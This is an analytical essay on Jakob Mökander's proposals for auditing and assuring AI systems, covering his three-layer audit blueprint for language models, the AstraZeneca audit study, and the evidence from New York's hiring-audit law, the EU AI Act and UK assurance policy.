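# Jakob Mökander's case for AI assurance and its limits

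## Who Jakob Mökander is and what he means by auditing and assurance

Jakob Mökander is a researcher in AI governance, the study of how states, companies and other bodies can steer the development and use of AI. He mainly studies auditing, in particular whether an independent examination of an AI system, or of the company behind it, can do for AI what financial audits do for company accounts. He submitted his doctoral thesis at the Oxford Internet Institute in 2023, under the philosopher Luciano Floridi, after a summer fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI and a final year as a visiting scholar at Princeton. The Knight First Amendment Institute's undated profile, *Jakob Mökander*, also lists earlier jobs at McKinsey and the Swedish embassy in New Delhi, a research fellowship at Yale's Digital Ethics Center, and the post of Director of Science and Technology Policy at the Tony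 Blair Institute for Global Change. He held that post when he appeared as a witness in the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Financing and Scaling UK science and technology* (2025). A January 2026 press release, the Tony Blair Institute's *AI isolationism “would be a mistake”* (2026), names him as a co-author of its paper on AI sovereignty but doesn't give his title.

His early work concerned automated decision-making systems, meaning software that judges, for example, loan applications or job candidates with little or no human intervention. Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, examined whether organisations could audit such systems against ethical principles. For his doctoral thesis of the same name, Mökander (2023) spent twelve months observing the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and went through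 an audit of this kind with an outside auditor. The thesis discloses that AstraZeneca also paid for the doctorate, which affects how far readers can rely on his account of that audit. *Auditing large language models* (2023) extended the idea to general-purpose models, with separate audits of the developer, the model and the products built on it. From 2024 his subject widened to assurance and public policy. He co-wrote a paper that year calling for a broader approach to assurance, and Mökander, Puddick and colleagues (2025), in *What the UK Thinks About AI*, examined public trust in AI.

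### What counts as an audit

An audit is a systematic and independent process of gathering and evaluating evidence about an entity's actions or properties and reporting the result to those concerned. Mökander (2023) describes both the function and the method of auditing in *Auditing of AI*, a review article that sets out most of his vocabulary. An audit functions as a governance mechanism that different parties can use for their own ends. A regulator can use it to find out whether a system is legal, a developer to reduce its risks, and a customer to decide whether to deal with a company. The method is a structured process that checks an entity's past or present behaviour "for consistency with predefined standards, regulations or norms".

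The second definition does more to distinguish audits, because many other things also help regulators and customers make decisions. Mökander attaches two conditions to it. The auditor must be operationally independent of the party under audit, and the baseline for judgement must be fixed beforehand. He is permissive about nearly everything else. The entity audited can be a person, an organisation, a technical system or some combination of them, and the baseline can be a law, a technical benchmark or a company's own policy.

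In 2021 Mökander and his co-authors defined ethics-based auditing more narrowly, as a check on what an organisation ought to do over and above legal compliance. A purely legal audit might have missed the problem with Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that was criticised in 2020 for scraping billions of images from social media, without users' consent, to build its training dataset. In his review, Mökander thought it unclear whether Clearview had broken the law, but evident that it had violated the expectations of customers and citizens.

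Ethics-based auditing does not settle which principles are the right ones. Some mathematical definitions of fairness exclude one another, so no system can satisfy them all. Mökander and colleagues want the organisation to choose a definition openly, justify the choice in public and be able to show that it kept to it. A clean audit result is therefore only as meaningful as the standard the organisation chose. They acknowledge that auditing is not morally good in itself and cannot guarantee good outcomes.

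As for what happens in such an audit, the frameworks they surveyed converge on a procedure that the Information Accountability Foundation summarised in eight steps:

1. Describe the purpose of the system.
2. Define the standards or verifiable criteria for assessing it.
3. Disclose the process, including the data and the parties involved.
4. Assess the system's impact on individuals, communities and its environment.
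5. Judge whether the benefits and the mitigated risks justify using it.
6. Determine how reliable, safe and transparent it is.
7. Document the results.
8. Repeat the evaluation periodically.

The criteria come second, before anyone has measured anything, which makes it harder to choose a standard the system already happens to meet.

### Assurance, certification and evaluation

Assurance is the set of methods, including audits, that provide evidence that an AI system is legal, ethical and technically robust. Mökander has sometimes used the two words interchangeably, as when he writes in the 2023 review of firms that sell auditing "(or 'assurance') services". Policy organisations mostly use "assurance" in the broader sense. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) counts audits, impact assessments, conformity assessments and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave)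 as forms of assurance. Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Recommendations for the G7 2025 Summit* (2025) likewise lists testing and evaluation alongside audits and certifications. The Tony Blair Institute, Mökander's employer, uses the word in much the same way. Its unsigned commentary *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026) defines assurance as the processes that "measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness" of AI systems, their components and the practices of those who develop them.

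Certification results in a certificate, an official document in which a third party attests that something has reached a certain status or level. An audit may provide the grounds for a certificate but need not lead to one, and an organisation can in principle audit itself for purely internal purposes.

Auditing and certification both need a baseline, but certification needs a firmer one. An audit can be useful even if it checks a company against rules that nobody else follows. A certificate is meant for people who don't know the company, and they learn little from it unless every holder has met the same predefined standard. Such standards are often missing for AI in public services. *Beyond accuracy: what AI assurance needs to establish in public services* (November 2026) found that UK and EU requirements call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds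 to providers and public bodies. Two systems could therefore satisfy the same requirement while meeting quite different standards.

The same paper contains a good example of a model evaluation, which measures what a model does. The researchers had an OpenAI model, GPT-4o, sort 1,200 questions put to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. They compared the results across eight configurations, against labels assigned by people, and across five repeats in which nothing had changed. An auditor could use this evidence about accuracy and stability, but would first have to know how much disagreement is too much, which the results don't establish. *Beyond accuracy* points out that variation that is harmless in exploratory work may need closer examination once the outputs feed into decisions about resources or services.

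### Kinds of audit

Mökander draws his distinctions between audits largely from three older practices: financial accounting, workplace safety and field experiments in the social sciences. The word "audit" did not mean the same thing in all three, and the differences have carried over into AI.

In Mökander's account, modern financial auditing began with the British Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844, which required directors to issue audited financial statements to investors. The auditor compared past transactions with an established baseline, which is known as a compliance audit. New York City's Local Law 144 requires this kind of audit for AI, barring employers from using an AI system in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the previous year. In the 1980s accountants added risk audits, which examine an organisation's processes for what might go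 wrong later. An AI risk audit would examine whether a developer has a working procedure for catching dangerous flaws before release, even if none has yet been found.

The distinction between internal and external audits also comes from accountancy, where the "three lines of defence" are management, internal auditors and external auditors, each with a different job. AstraZeneca's audit was external because the company brought in an outside auditor instead of using its own audit department.

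Social scientists use "audit" for a more adversarial kind of study, in which the auditor has no privileged access and often hopes to expose an injustice. In a 2004 experiment that Mökander describes, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés, varying whether the name sounded white or black. Similar résumés drew 50% more callbacks when the name sounded white. The employers had not agreed to take part, and asking them would have undermined the study by alerting them to it. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru worked in this tradition in 2018 when they showed that commercial systems for classifying faces by gender were much more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women.

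In a collaborative audit, the company gives the auditor access. The auditor can then see more than an outsider could, but the company can withdraw that access. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also relies on the goodwill of laboratories to test unreleased models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make companies share their models. Mökander borrows a further worry from the accounting scholar Michael Power, who called financial auditing a "ritual of verification" whose primary function is to produce comfort.

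The review's central distinction is between narrow and broad conceptions of auditing. In the narrow conception, an auditor feeds a system many different inputs and studies the outputs. (Confusingly, Mökander calls this approach "technology-oriented" in one place and "impact-oriented" in another.) The broad conception covers governance audits, which examine how an organisation trains staff, assembles data, tests systems before release and monitors them afterwards. Safety auditing is the model for this. Mökander cites evidence that most accidents in engineered systems come from flawed requirements or handling errors rather than broken components, so safety auditors spend much of their effort on an organisation's culture.

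If a recruitment system rejects too many women, a narrow audit can prove it without the developer's help but is poorly suited to finding out why. A broad audit might trace the fault to unrepresentative training data or to a test that nobody ran, but an auditor who read only the procedures could find them all in order while the system went on discriminating. Mökander argues that a workable audit needs elements of both approaches, and complains that the researchers who work on one seldom talk to those who work on the other.

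Audits also differ in when they take place and, separately, in whether they are one-off or continuous. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act provided for conformity assessments of high-risk systems before they reach the market and for monitoring afterwards. New York's bias audit is a snapshot, even when an employer repeats it every year on a system already in use. As an example of continuous auditing, Mökander cites researchers who built virtual agents that imitate people using search engines. This design can track the results over time and flag unequal treatment as it appears. Mökander and colleagues favour continuous auditing because the systems they have in mind adapt to their surroundings, so a result from the day of release may not hold for long.

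### Is a laboratory's own testing an audit?

Suppose an AI laboratory tests a new model for dangerous capabilities, is satisfied with the results and releases it. Has it audited the model?

The review quotes a definition by Danaë Metaxa and colleagues, in which auditing an algorithm means repeatedly and systematically giving it inputs and inferring from its responses how it works inside. Taken literally, this narrow conception of auditing includes pre-release testing, no matter who does it.

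Under Mökander's own definition, whether testing counts as an audit depends on facts about the laboratory and not about the tests. Employees can carry out an audit, because the 2021 article allows the auditor to be "a specially designated function within larger organisations", as long as the audit runs independently of the regular chain of command. If the testers answer to the manager who wants the model released, they have carried out an evaluation. If a separate audit function runs the same tests and reports to the board, that is an internal audit, provided that it compares the results with a threshold the company wrote down beforehand.

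This seems the right place to draw the line, though it is a generous one. Mökander and colleagues require independence because it lowers the risk of collusion and makes clear who is responsible when something fails. A separate reporting line works well for clarifying responsibility but does less to prevent collusion, since employees who own shares in the company gain from a successful launch whoever their manager is. Outsiders also cannot easily see a company's chain of command. Readers learn little from a laboratory's announcement that it has audited its own model unless the laboratory also discloses who ran the audit, what baseline they used, and who received the findings. Mökander warns in the thesis that such claims are hard to verify without a shared understanding of the term "audit", and may do harm by creating a false sense of security.

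An evaluation by outsiders is not necessarily an audit either. The AI Security Institute is not part of any laboratory, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release evaluations with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. That is valuable evidence, but under Mökander's definition a list of vulnerabilities becomes an audit finding only when someone compares it with a standard set in advance.

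## Why he thinks audits can help govern AI

Mökander has written more about how to audit AI than about the reasons for doing so. In *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024) ask how audits could work well if policymakers and companies already want them, and state that their primary aim is not to argue for auditing such systems. His own reasons for wanting audits rest on three premises, which he repeats in almost the same words across his publications.

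### The three premises

Mökander starts from the idea that regular and transparent procedures contribute to good governance. A recruiter who notices that a rule produces absurd results can stop and reconsider it, but a program keeps applying it, so Mökander concludes in his thesis that the people who design the system have to do the ethical thinking beforehand. A single program may also screen applicants for many companies, and any bias it has affects hiring at all of them. If developers follow a fixed procedure and record who decided what, outsiders can trace a harmful decision to somebody who can answer for it.

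He also holds that looking for risks early prevents harm, and his argument is partly about cost. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, cite a 2010 estimate that a software bug can cost up to 15 times more to fix during testing than during design. The estimate is a good reason to look early, but it doesn't show that an early search will find the risks of a modern AI model, whose behaviour even its developers can't fully predict.

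The remaining premise is that an independent auditor is more objective. A company's own experts may overlook serious flaws because they expect their procedures to work, and managers can ignore an internal report that threatens the business.

In the thesis Mökander calls these ideas "core assumptions", which seems accurate, since he cites other people's work for them but does not test them himself. His best example is Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's study of gender classification systems. After they published their findings, the companies behind the systems quickly made them more accurate. *Auditing large language models* treats this as a sign that the companies had managed their risks badly, not that the problem was insoluble. The episode suggests that outside scrutiny can improve a product. But Buolamwini and Gebru worked without the companies' help, on systems already in commercial use,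 so the episode supports his case for independence much more than his case for early, collaborative audits.

Mökander and Floridi (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, claim that audits have many benefits. Managers can learn from an audit what their systems are doing, and people can learn why a system decided against them and how to contest the decision. Audits can also allow each sector its own approach, relieve suffering by anticipating harm, and assign responsibility through existing institutions. Where interests conflict, an authorised auditor can examine sensitive information that the company would not show to the public. Mökander and Floridi also expect more satisfied users and economic growth, because people who distrust a technology may not use it even when it would help them. In a longer article the same year, Mökander and colleagues call such advantages "potential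 and far from being guaranteed".

### Seven claims about language models

A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. One company usually trains it and many others adapt it, sometimes for purposes that the first company never considered. *Auditing large language models* makes seven claims about what this means for auditors:

1. Audits that check only compliance are unlikely to provide adequate assurance. They need a fixed standard, and in 2023 standards for language models had yet to emerge. Rules for a single sector don't fit a model that people use in many sectors.
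2. The auditors must be external. Internal auditors may collude with their colleagues, and the risk is greater when capabilities are rising fast and competition is strong.
3. Developers and auditors must actively collaborate. Outsiders often have no access to the inside of a model, and the developer has the expertise and resources to evaluate it.
4. Auditors must examine both the organisation and the technology. The developer is best placed to deal with problems in the sourcing of training data, whereas other problems appear only in a particular product.
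5. Technical audits need significant changes. Auditors have mostly used them on systems with one function in a familiar setting, such as analysing radiology images.
6. Audits of the model itself have a key role. Developers know little about how others will use their model, so somebody needs to find its limitations and tell those users.
7. Some auditing must continue after release. A one-off check can miss capabilities that emerge later, and some models go on learning from new data.

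Most of these claims follow fairly directly from how companies build and sell language models, but the claim about collaboration has weaker support. Mökander and his co-authors write that previous research has shown that audits work best when both sides cooperate, but they cite *The Audit Society* by Michael Power, a critic who described financial auditing as a ritual that produces comfort. A collaborative audit could produce that comfort without reducing any risk. Mökander and his co-authors accept that people may reasonably doubt how independent a collaborative auditor can be.

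### What the three layers examine

Their blueprint has three layers, beginning with a governance audit of the company that trains the model. The auditor judges whether the company's management and quality controls can catch the risks particular to language models, compiles a chronological record of the model's development, and establishes who is responsible for what. The auditor needs the highest level of access for this, covering documents, premises, staff and training data, under non-disclosure agreements. The full report goes to the company's management and directors, who usually don't publish it. Regulators and product developers may receive selected parts.

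A model audit takes place after the initial training and before anyone adapts the model for a product. Because there is no particular use to test yet, the auditor can try the model on many possible tasks and combine the results, or inspect features such as the training data directly. Mökander and his co-authors suggest examining at least four characteristics: performance, robustness (how the model copes with unexpected or hostile inputs), information security (how hard it is to extract training data from it) and truthfulness. For truthfulness they mention TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions in 38 subject areas, but warn that a model that scores well may still be untruthful in a specialised field. The auditor needs access to the model's parameters and training data, but not to the company's internal processes. The audit produces a report on the model's capabilities and limitations.

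An application audit examines a product built on a model. In one part, the functionality audit, the auditor checks whether the product's purpose is legal and ethical, and whether it matches the uses the model's developer intended. In another, the impact audit, the auditor disregards the purpose and studies the product's effects on users, social groups and the environment, before release and continuously afterwards. The auditor typically needs little access, because they can learn a lot from public information and from comparing inputs with outputs. The audit produces logs of the product's effects, and Mökander and his co-authors want the results made public, at least in summary.

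Each audit supplies information for the others. The application auditor uses the model report to check whether the product's developer has allowed for the model's known weaknesses. The logs go back to the model's developer, who should use them to redesign the model and update its documentation. The governance auditor checks that the developer has a procedure for doing this. Different firms can carry out the three audits, since few auditors understand corporate governance, machine learning and a field such as medicine equally well.

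### One hiring tool, three audits

Suppose a software firm buys access to a language model and builds a tool on it that ranks job applicants. Mökander's thesis describes a similar real case at Amazon, which trained a recruitment tool on past résumés, mostly from men. The tool learned to downgrade résumés containing words associated with women. Amazon scrapped it after a year and maintains that its recruiters never relied on the recommendations alone.

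The governance auditor starts with the company that trained the language model. In its documentation, the company permits customers to use the model in hiring only if a person reviews every rejection. Nobody at the company is responsible for customers' complaints about bias. The model auditor then finds that the model associates engineering with men and includes this in the report.

The application auditor takes both findings to the software firm. In the functionality audit, the auditor checks whether the tool complies with local law, whether a person reviews the rejections, and whether the firm has done anything about the association with men. In the impact audit, the auditor submits pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, then tracks how many women reach the shortlist after the launch. If the number falls, the logs go to the model's developer, who has to show at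 the next governance audit that somebody now deals with them.

Mökander and his co-authors want governance and model audits to be obligatory for every company that designs and distributes language models, but would use application audits "more selectively". This looks like the weakest point of the design. In the hiring case, the obligatory audits would reveal the association between engineering and men, but only the application audit would reveal whether the tool turned women away. They concede in *Auditing large language models* that it is hard to say anything meaningful about unjust discrimination at the level of the model, because what counts as unjust depends on the context. The continuous monitoring they call for in their seventh claim also takes place in the application audit. They partly address this problem by advising developers to make application audits a condition of using their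 models, but this would leave companies to police their own customers.

The software firm's internal procedures would also go unaudited. Mökander and his co-authors considered governance audits for firms that build on language models but decided there were too many such firms for this to be practical. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider* (2026) makes the related criticism that current audits mostly cover either models or whole deployed systems, and not the components in between or how they interact. The hiring tool might go wrong because of the firm's instructions to the model or the program that extracts text from résumés. The application auditor could see that the rankings were unfair without knowing which part to fix.

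### The evidence from documents, interviews and AstraZeneca

Mökander and his co-authors developed the blueprint through reading and consultation, without a trial. They reviewed 126 documents, compared the problems of language models with what existing audits could do, and looked for the smallest set of audits that would satisfy their claims. They refined the draft through more than 20 interviews with researchers, professional auditors, policymakers and developers at leading AI laboratories. This is a sensible way to design a procedure, but it can't show that the procedure works, and they describe designing one as "an art, not a science". The abstract for a talk by Mökander, announced for 28 March 2023, describes the blueprint as "still work in progress" (Princeton University, *CITP Seminar*, 2023).

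The AstraZeneca study comes closer to a test, because Mökander and Floridi observed a real ethics-based audit. In late 2021, a professional services firm that they agreed not to name compared the company's practices with the ethical principles it had published a year earlier. The auditors reviewed company-wide procedures, then examined selected AI projects in depth. They interviewed staff and read documents but did not run technical tests on any model. One puzzled employee said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" Even this relatively light audit lasted 14 weeks and took around 2,000 person-hours.

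During their year of observation, Mökander and Floridi joined meetings online and interviewed 18 people. Mökander got access to the company through the relationship behind his AstraZeneca-funded studentship. The university administered the money, and they describe their work as academically independent, but acknowledge that researchers in this position may feel pressure to produce findings the company wants to hear.

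The difficulties they report are mostly managerial. AstraZeneca had trouble deciding what counted as AI, and one manager insisted that the team was only using long-established statistics. The company settled the matter with a list of examples, which exempted a routine statistical test but included an automated test that sorted patients into groups for a clinical trial. The list was not an inventory of the company's AI systems, so the auditors depended on AstraZeneca to identify and select projects for close examination. This seriously limits their independence, because a company that selects the projects can leave out its worst one.

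Departments also disagreed about what "risk" meant, with researchers thinking of patients and commercial staff thinking of money and contracts. AstraZeneca spent more than six months writing its principles and another year spreading them through the company, yet some employees hadn't heard of the compliance document by the time of the audit. Systems bought from suppliers were even harder to audit, because neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could fully examine a supplier's data and internal processes. One employee asked an outside partner for the training data but didn't get it. The software firm in the hiring example could easily have the same problem.

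The approaching audit prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams and set up procedures for following them. The auditors learned more from open-ended questions than they could have from a checklist. Mökander and Floridi's study is therefore reasonable evidence that an audit can change how a company organises itself. The study does not show that AstraZeneca's AI became safer or fairer, because Mökander and Floridi chose not to measure the effects on the systems and had no comparison company.

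### His replies to three objections

Mökander and his co-authors reject the objection that auditing applications is enough because a model harms people only when somebody uses it. They call this a false dichotomy, since some risks arise only in a particular product, but others, such as those from badly sourced training data, are easier to manage earlier. They add that developers remain responsible for foreseeable risks at the stages they control. The case of the AstraZeneca employee who couldn't obtain a supplier's data illustrates why Mökander and his co-authors are right.

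Critics can also point out that no audit resolves a conflict between values. Mökander and colleagues give the example of collecting more personal data to make facial recognition less racially biased, which reduces people's privacy. They reply, as they do about rival definitions of fairness, that the company should choose openly and defend its choice. This is persuasive only if the public learns what the company chose. Under the blueprint, companies would usually keep their governance reports private, and those reports would cover many of the decisions about training data.

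Mökander largely agrees with the objection that such audits are too hard to design. Developers keep retraining open-source models and uploading new versions, so it is unclear which version to audit and when. People also disagree about what counts as disinformation or hate speech. He doesn't think these problems justify giving up on audits, because an audit that misses some risks can still work alongside other safeguards.

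He has been open about how much an audit can miss. In 2021 Mökander and Floridi listed 16 constraints in four groups:

- **Conceptual:** people disagree about ethical principles; values conflict; the side effects of complex systems are hard to quantify; simplified explanations lose information.
- **Technical:** AI systems can be opaque; audits can put private data at risk; fixed compliance steps don't suit software that developers change constantly; tests may not predict behaviour in real use.
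- **Economic and social:** audits may burden some sectors or groups more than others; they may discourage innovation; companies may try to cheat; AI may change society in ways that make it unclear when to audit; audits may reinforce existing power structures.
- **Organisational and institutional:** it is unclear who audits whom; auditors may lack access or information; AI systems cross national borders.

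*Auditing large language models* reduces the list to three limits. Metrics for concepts such as truthfulness may lack construct validity, there is no established set of institutions to carry out the audits, and technical measures cannot address every risk. Job losses from automation, for example, may call for political reform instead.

Mökander maintains that the limits of auditing are no argument against its "complementary usefulness". He is right logically, but this doesn't show that any particular audit is useful. A useful audit has to reveal something that people would otherwise have missed, somebody has to be able to act on what it finds, and it must not displace a stronger safeguard. In his thesis he cites a critic, Munn, who argues that companies adopt voluntary measures to avoid or delay regulation. Mökander and his co-authors answered this worry in 2021 by insisting that regulators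 keep the ultimate power to impose sanctions. His case for auditing as a complement is strong when regulators have that power, but much weaker for a voluntary audit like AstraZeneca's, where the company set the standard, helped to choose the projects and could decide for itself what to do about the results.

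## Who should audit, and with what legal backing

Mökander wants auditors to be outsiders, but he also wants companies to work closely with them. These demands are in tension because a company that lets an auditor in can also decide how much the auditor sees, and an auditor who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be agreeable.

A company can influence its auditor by choosing it, paying its fee, limiting its access and deciding who reads the report. Collaboration in Mökander's sense requires the company to explain its systems and open them up. It doesn't require the company to pick the auditor, set the fee or keep the findings private. If somebody else controlled those decisions, an audit could be both external and collaborative. Mökander has mostly left open who that should be.

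### Five possible auditors

*Auditing large language models* lists five kinds of body that could conduct audits, each with a precedent in another field. Mökander and his co-authors discuss only the private firm and the government agency in any detail. The other judgements below are inferences from how each body is funded and where it gets its authority.

| Auditor and precedent | Independence | Expertise | Access | Legitimacy |
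|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private firm (accountancy firms) | Weak if the developer chooses and pays it | Competition pushes it to keep up | By contract, so the client can limit it | Depends on reputation and on published results |
| Government agency (US Food and Drug Administration) | Strong towards companies, weaker towards ministers | Depends on whether it can recruit | Strong if a statute grants it | Strong at home, uncertain abroad |
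| Industry body (British Safety Council) | Operationally separate, but members pay the fees | Can draw on its members | Through membership rules | Open to the charge of self-regulation |
| Non-profit (Rainforest Alliance) | Free of client fees, but needs donors and grants | Varies | None as of right | Can be high with the public |
| International organisation (International Atomic Energy Agency) | Strong towards any one company, less so towards member states | Can pool specialists from many countries | Needs agreement between states | Potentially the widest |

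Mökander and his co-authors see a risk of collusion if private firms do the auditing, because a firm has to stay on good terms with developers to remain in business. A government agency would be more independent and its audits more uniform, but they worry that it could slow down releases and stifle innovation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit Britain's AI Security Institute with bringing top technical talent into government, which suggests that an agency can attract expertise even though it pays less than the industry.

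A country can use more than one of the five. Medical regulators already test new devices before launch, so they could do the application audit of a medical product built on a language model, while a different body examined the model.

Mökander and his co-authors give two reasons for not choosing who should audit. Different auditing institutions were already emerging in different countries and sectors, and any external auditor could adopt their blueprint. They conclude that the blueprint's effectiveness doesn't depend on institutional design, yet in the same passage they write that an auditing procedure "will only be as good as the institution delivering it". These claims contradict each other, and the evidence from elsewhere favours the second.

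The best of that evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally hired and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 plants. The researchers assigned auditors at random to about half of the plants, paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants they audited went on to pollute less. The experiment left the auditors' job much the same but changed who chose them, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work. Mökander can describe what an auditor should examine without specifying these arrangements, but he needs to specify them to claim that the audit will work.

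### Three critics and New York's hiring law

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power argues that auditors tend to examine an organisation's systems of control instead of its actual work, and that organisations reshape themselves to be easy to audit. When an audit fails to prevent a scandal, people usually demand more auditing.

Mökander's best reply is that governance audits should be combined with technical ones, so a developer with perfect paperwork would still have to hand over its model for testing. This is a good answer for the model and its products, but not for the governance audit. There, the auditor studies procedures and reports privately to the company's own management, which is close to the situation Power describes.

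In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and colleagues (2022) consider auditors whom no company has invited. They compare audit systems in fields such as finance, environmental protection and health, and conclude that audits alone are unlikely to make anyone accountable. They call for institutions that let third parties take part effectively.

Mökander could accept nearly all of this. His blueprint leaves the choice of auditor and the action that follows an audit outside its scope, so it offers no alternative to their proposals. He and his co-authors also support public registries of application audit results, partly because regulators could use them for enforcement. An uninvited researcher could carry out much of an application audit, but a model audit requires someone with the power to make the developer give access to the model and its training data. Mökander's case for collaboration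 gives no reason why a regulator shouldn't have that power.

In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed, Ojewale and colleagues (2024) look at audits by regulators, law firms, journalists, academics, civil society groups and consultants, and find that only some lead to accountability. Mökander can answer this objection as he did in 2021, by saying that regulators must keep the power to impose sanctions, but this makes the value of an audit depend on people outside it.

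New York City's Local Law 144 is a useful test because it makes independent audits compulsory. Employers who use a covered hiring tool must have it audited for bias, publish a summary of the audit, and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They found reports from 18 and notices from 13.

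The other employers may not have broken the law. The law covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no published audit may have no such tool or may have decided that the law doesn't apply, and an outsider can't tell which.

The city's enforcement agency didn't do much better. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reports that the agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, whereas the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The agency relied largely on complaints. Applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know an employer has used, and the agency had received two complaints in about two years.

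Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*. They conclude that the law did not clearly define which tools it covers or what makes an auditor independent, so companies and auditors had to work out the rules between them. A legal mandate therefore needs a firm definition of who is covered and an inspector who actively checks for violations. Mökander has said little about either in his work on language models, although he had encountered the problem of defining scope at AstraZeneca and in the EU's plans for AI.

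### What European law requires

In *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) read the EU's draft AI Act as a proposal for a Europe-wide auditing system under other names. The draft sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. It banned a few uses, such as general-purpose social scoring, and left most systems almost unregulated. It required conformity assessments and post-market monitoring only for the "high-risk" systems in between.

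Mökander and his co-authors called the draft a good starting point, disagreeing both with critics who said it would stifle innovation and with those who said it was too lenient on the largest technology companies. They wanted changes in seven areas. Above all, they wanted vague concepts turned into verifiable criteria and stronger safeguards where providers checked their own systems. The weak safeguards mattered a great deal because the draft allowed self-assessment for most stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools.

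This scheme was organised around uses, so it fitted language models badly, since they have no single use. In 2023 *Auditing large language models* said it was still uncertain how the draft should apply to them. Mökander and his co-authors wanted governance and model audits for every developer, but the draft did not clearly provide for either.

The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, fills part of this gap with separate rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to document new models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a measure of total computation). Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by trying to make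 them misbehave, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

This resembles Mökander's model audit with some of the governance audit added, except that developers examine themselves. The Act does not require them to hire an external auditor. But developers who sign a voluntary code of practice agree to have qualified outsiders test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator.

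Unlike a hired auditor, the European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began to apply in August 2026. Developers still do the routine testing, but a public authority has the right to check, which addresses the worry about collusion better than a market of private auditors would. The arrangement could still fail as New York's did if the Commission seldom checks.

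### The proposal for Britain

Britain had no comparable law when Mökander considered the question there. The Tony Blair Institute's position paper *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) lists him first among six authors and notes that co-authors need not agree with every point. It is therefore reasonable evidence of the direction of his thinking, but not of his view on each recommendation. The Institute also consulted people from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, without asking them to endorse the result.

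The government was then planning a bill on frontier models. Mökander and his co-authors wanted the bill to make the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, an independent statutory body. The institute would develop methods for evaluating models, promote international standards and support third-party assessments. It would also monitor whether developers kept their commitments and publish what it found, but it would not enforce anything. They thought it would lose the trust that made companies cooperate if it became a regulator.

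Enforcement would fall mainly to existing regulators. Ministers might get temporary powers to impose penalties, and a new regulator for frontier AI might eventually be necessary. The paper acknowledges that a single country can do little, because fines have limited effect on companies' behaviour, most developers are abroad, and Britain would struggle to block a release worldwide. It also warns that voluntary codes are often ignored when nobody monitors or enforces them.

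Most of the evaluations would come from a market in which developers, who would remain responsible for the safety of their models, buy assurance from independent private firms. The government could start this market by committing to purchases in advance. *Auditing large language models* had identified a risk of collusion when private firms provide audits. A public institute that sets the standards and reports on compliance would reduce that risk but wouldn't remove it while developers chose and paid the firms.

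The market has also been slow to develop. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* finds that demand for independent assurance is lower than its value warrants, and that assurers often can't access the systems and documents they need. These problems probably reinforce each other, since a buyer has little reason to pay for an assessment by someone who hasn't seen the system.

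The Tony Blair Institute returned to the subject in *AI-Assurance Ecosystems*, which presents assurance as vital to safe deployment, public trust and economic growth. The Institute's listing names no authors, so the paper reflects the position of Mökander's employer and not necessarily his own.

### Access by permission

The government published a roadmap for third-party assurance in September 2025 that largely follows the market route. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, it aims to make the industry more professional and worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, and includes an £11 million fund for new assurance technology. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) announced in June that a government-backed consortium would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics for assurance practitioners and a framework of the skills they need. Cavanaugh and Camilleri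 still treated the roadmap as current policy that November.

A code of ethics may produce better assessors, but it doesn't give them access to developers' models. Britain's AI Security Institute relies on goodwill for that access, and lost it in September 2026. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked the leading laboratories to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days.

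The episode complicates the argument for keeping the institute out of regulation. Mökander and his co-authors feared that regulatory powers would spoil the institute's relations with companies, but the obstacle here was a foreign government, and good relations with the companies didn't help. A British power to compel access might not have helped much either. A laboratory under pressure from Washington would have had to choose between the two governments, and the 2024 paper had already warned that Britain should be realistic about its negotiating power.

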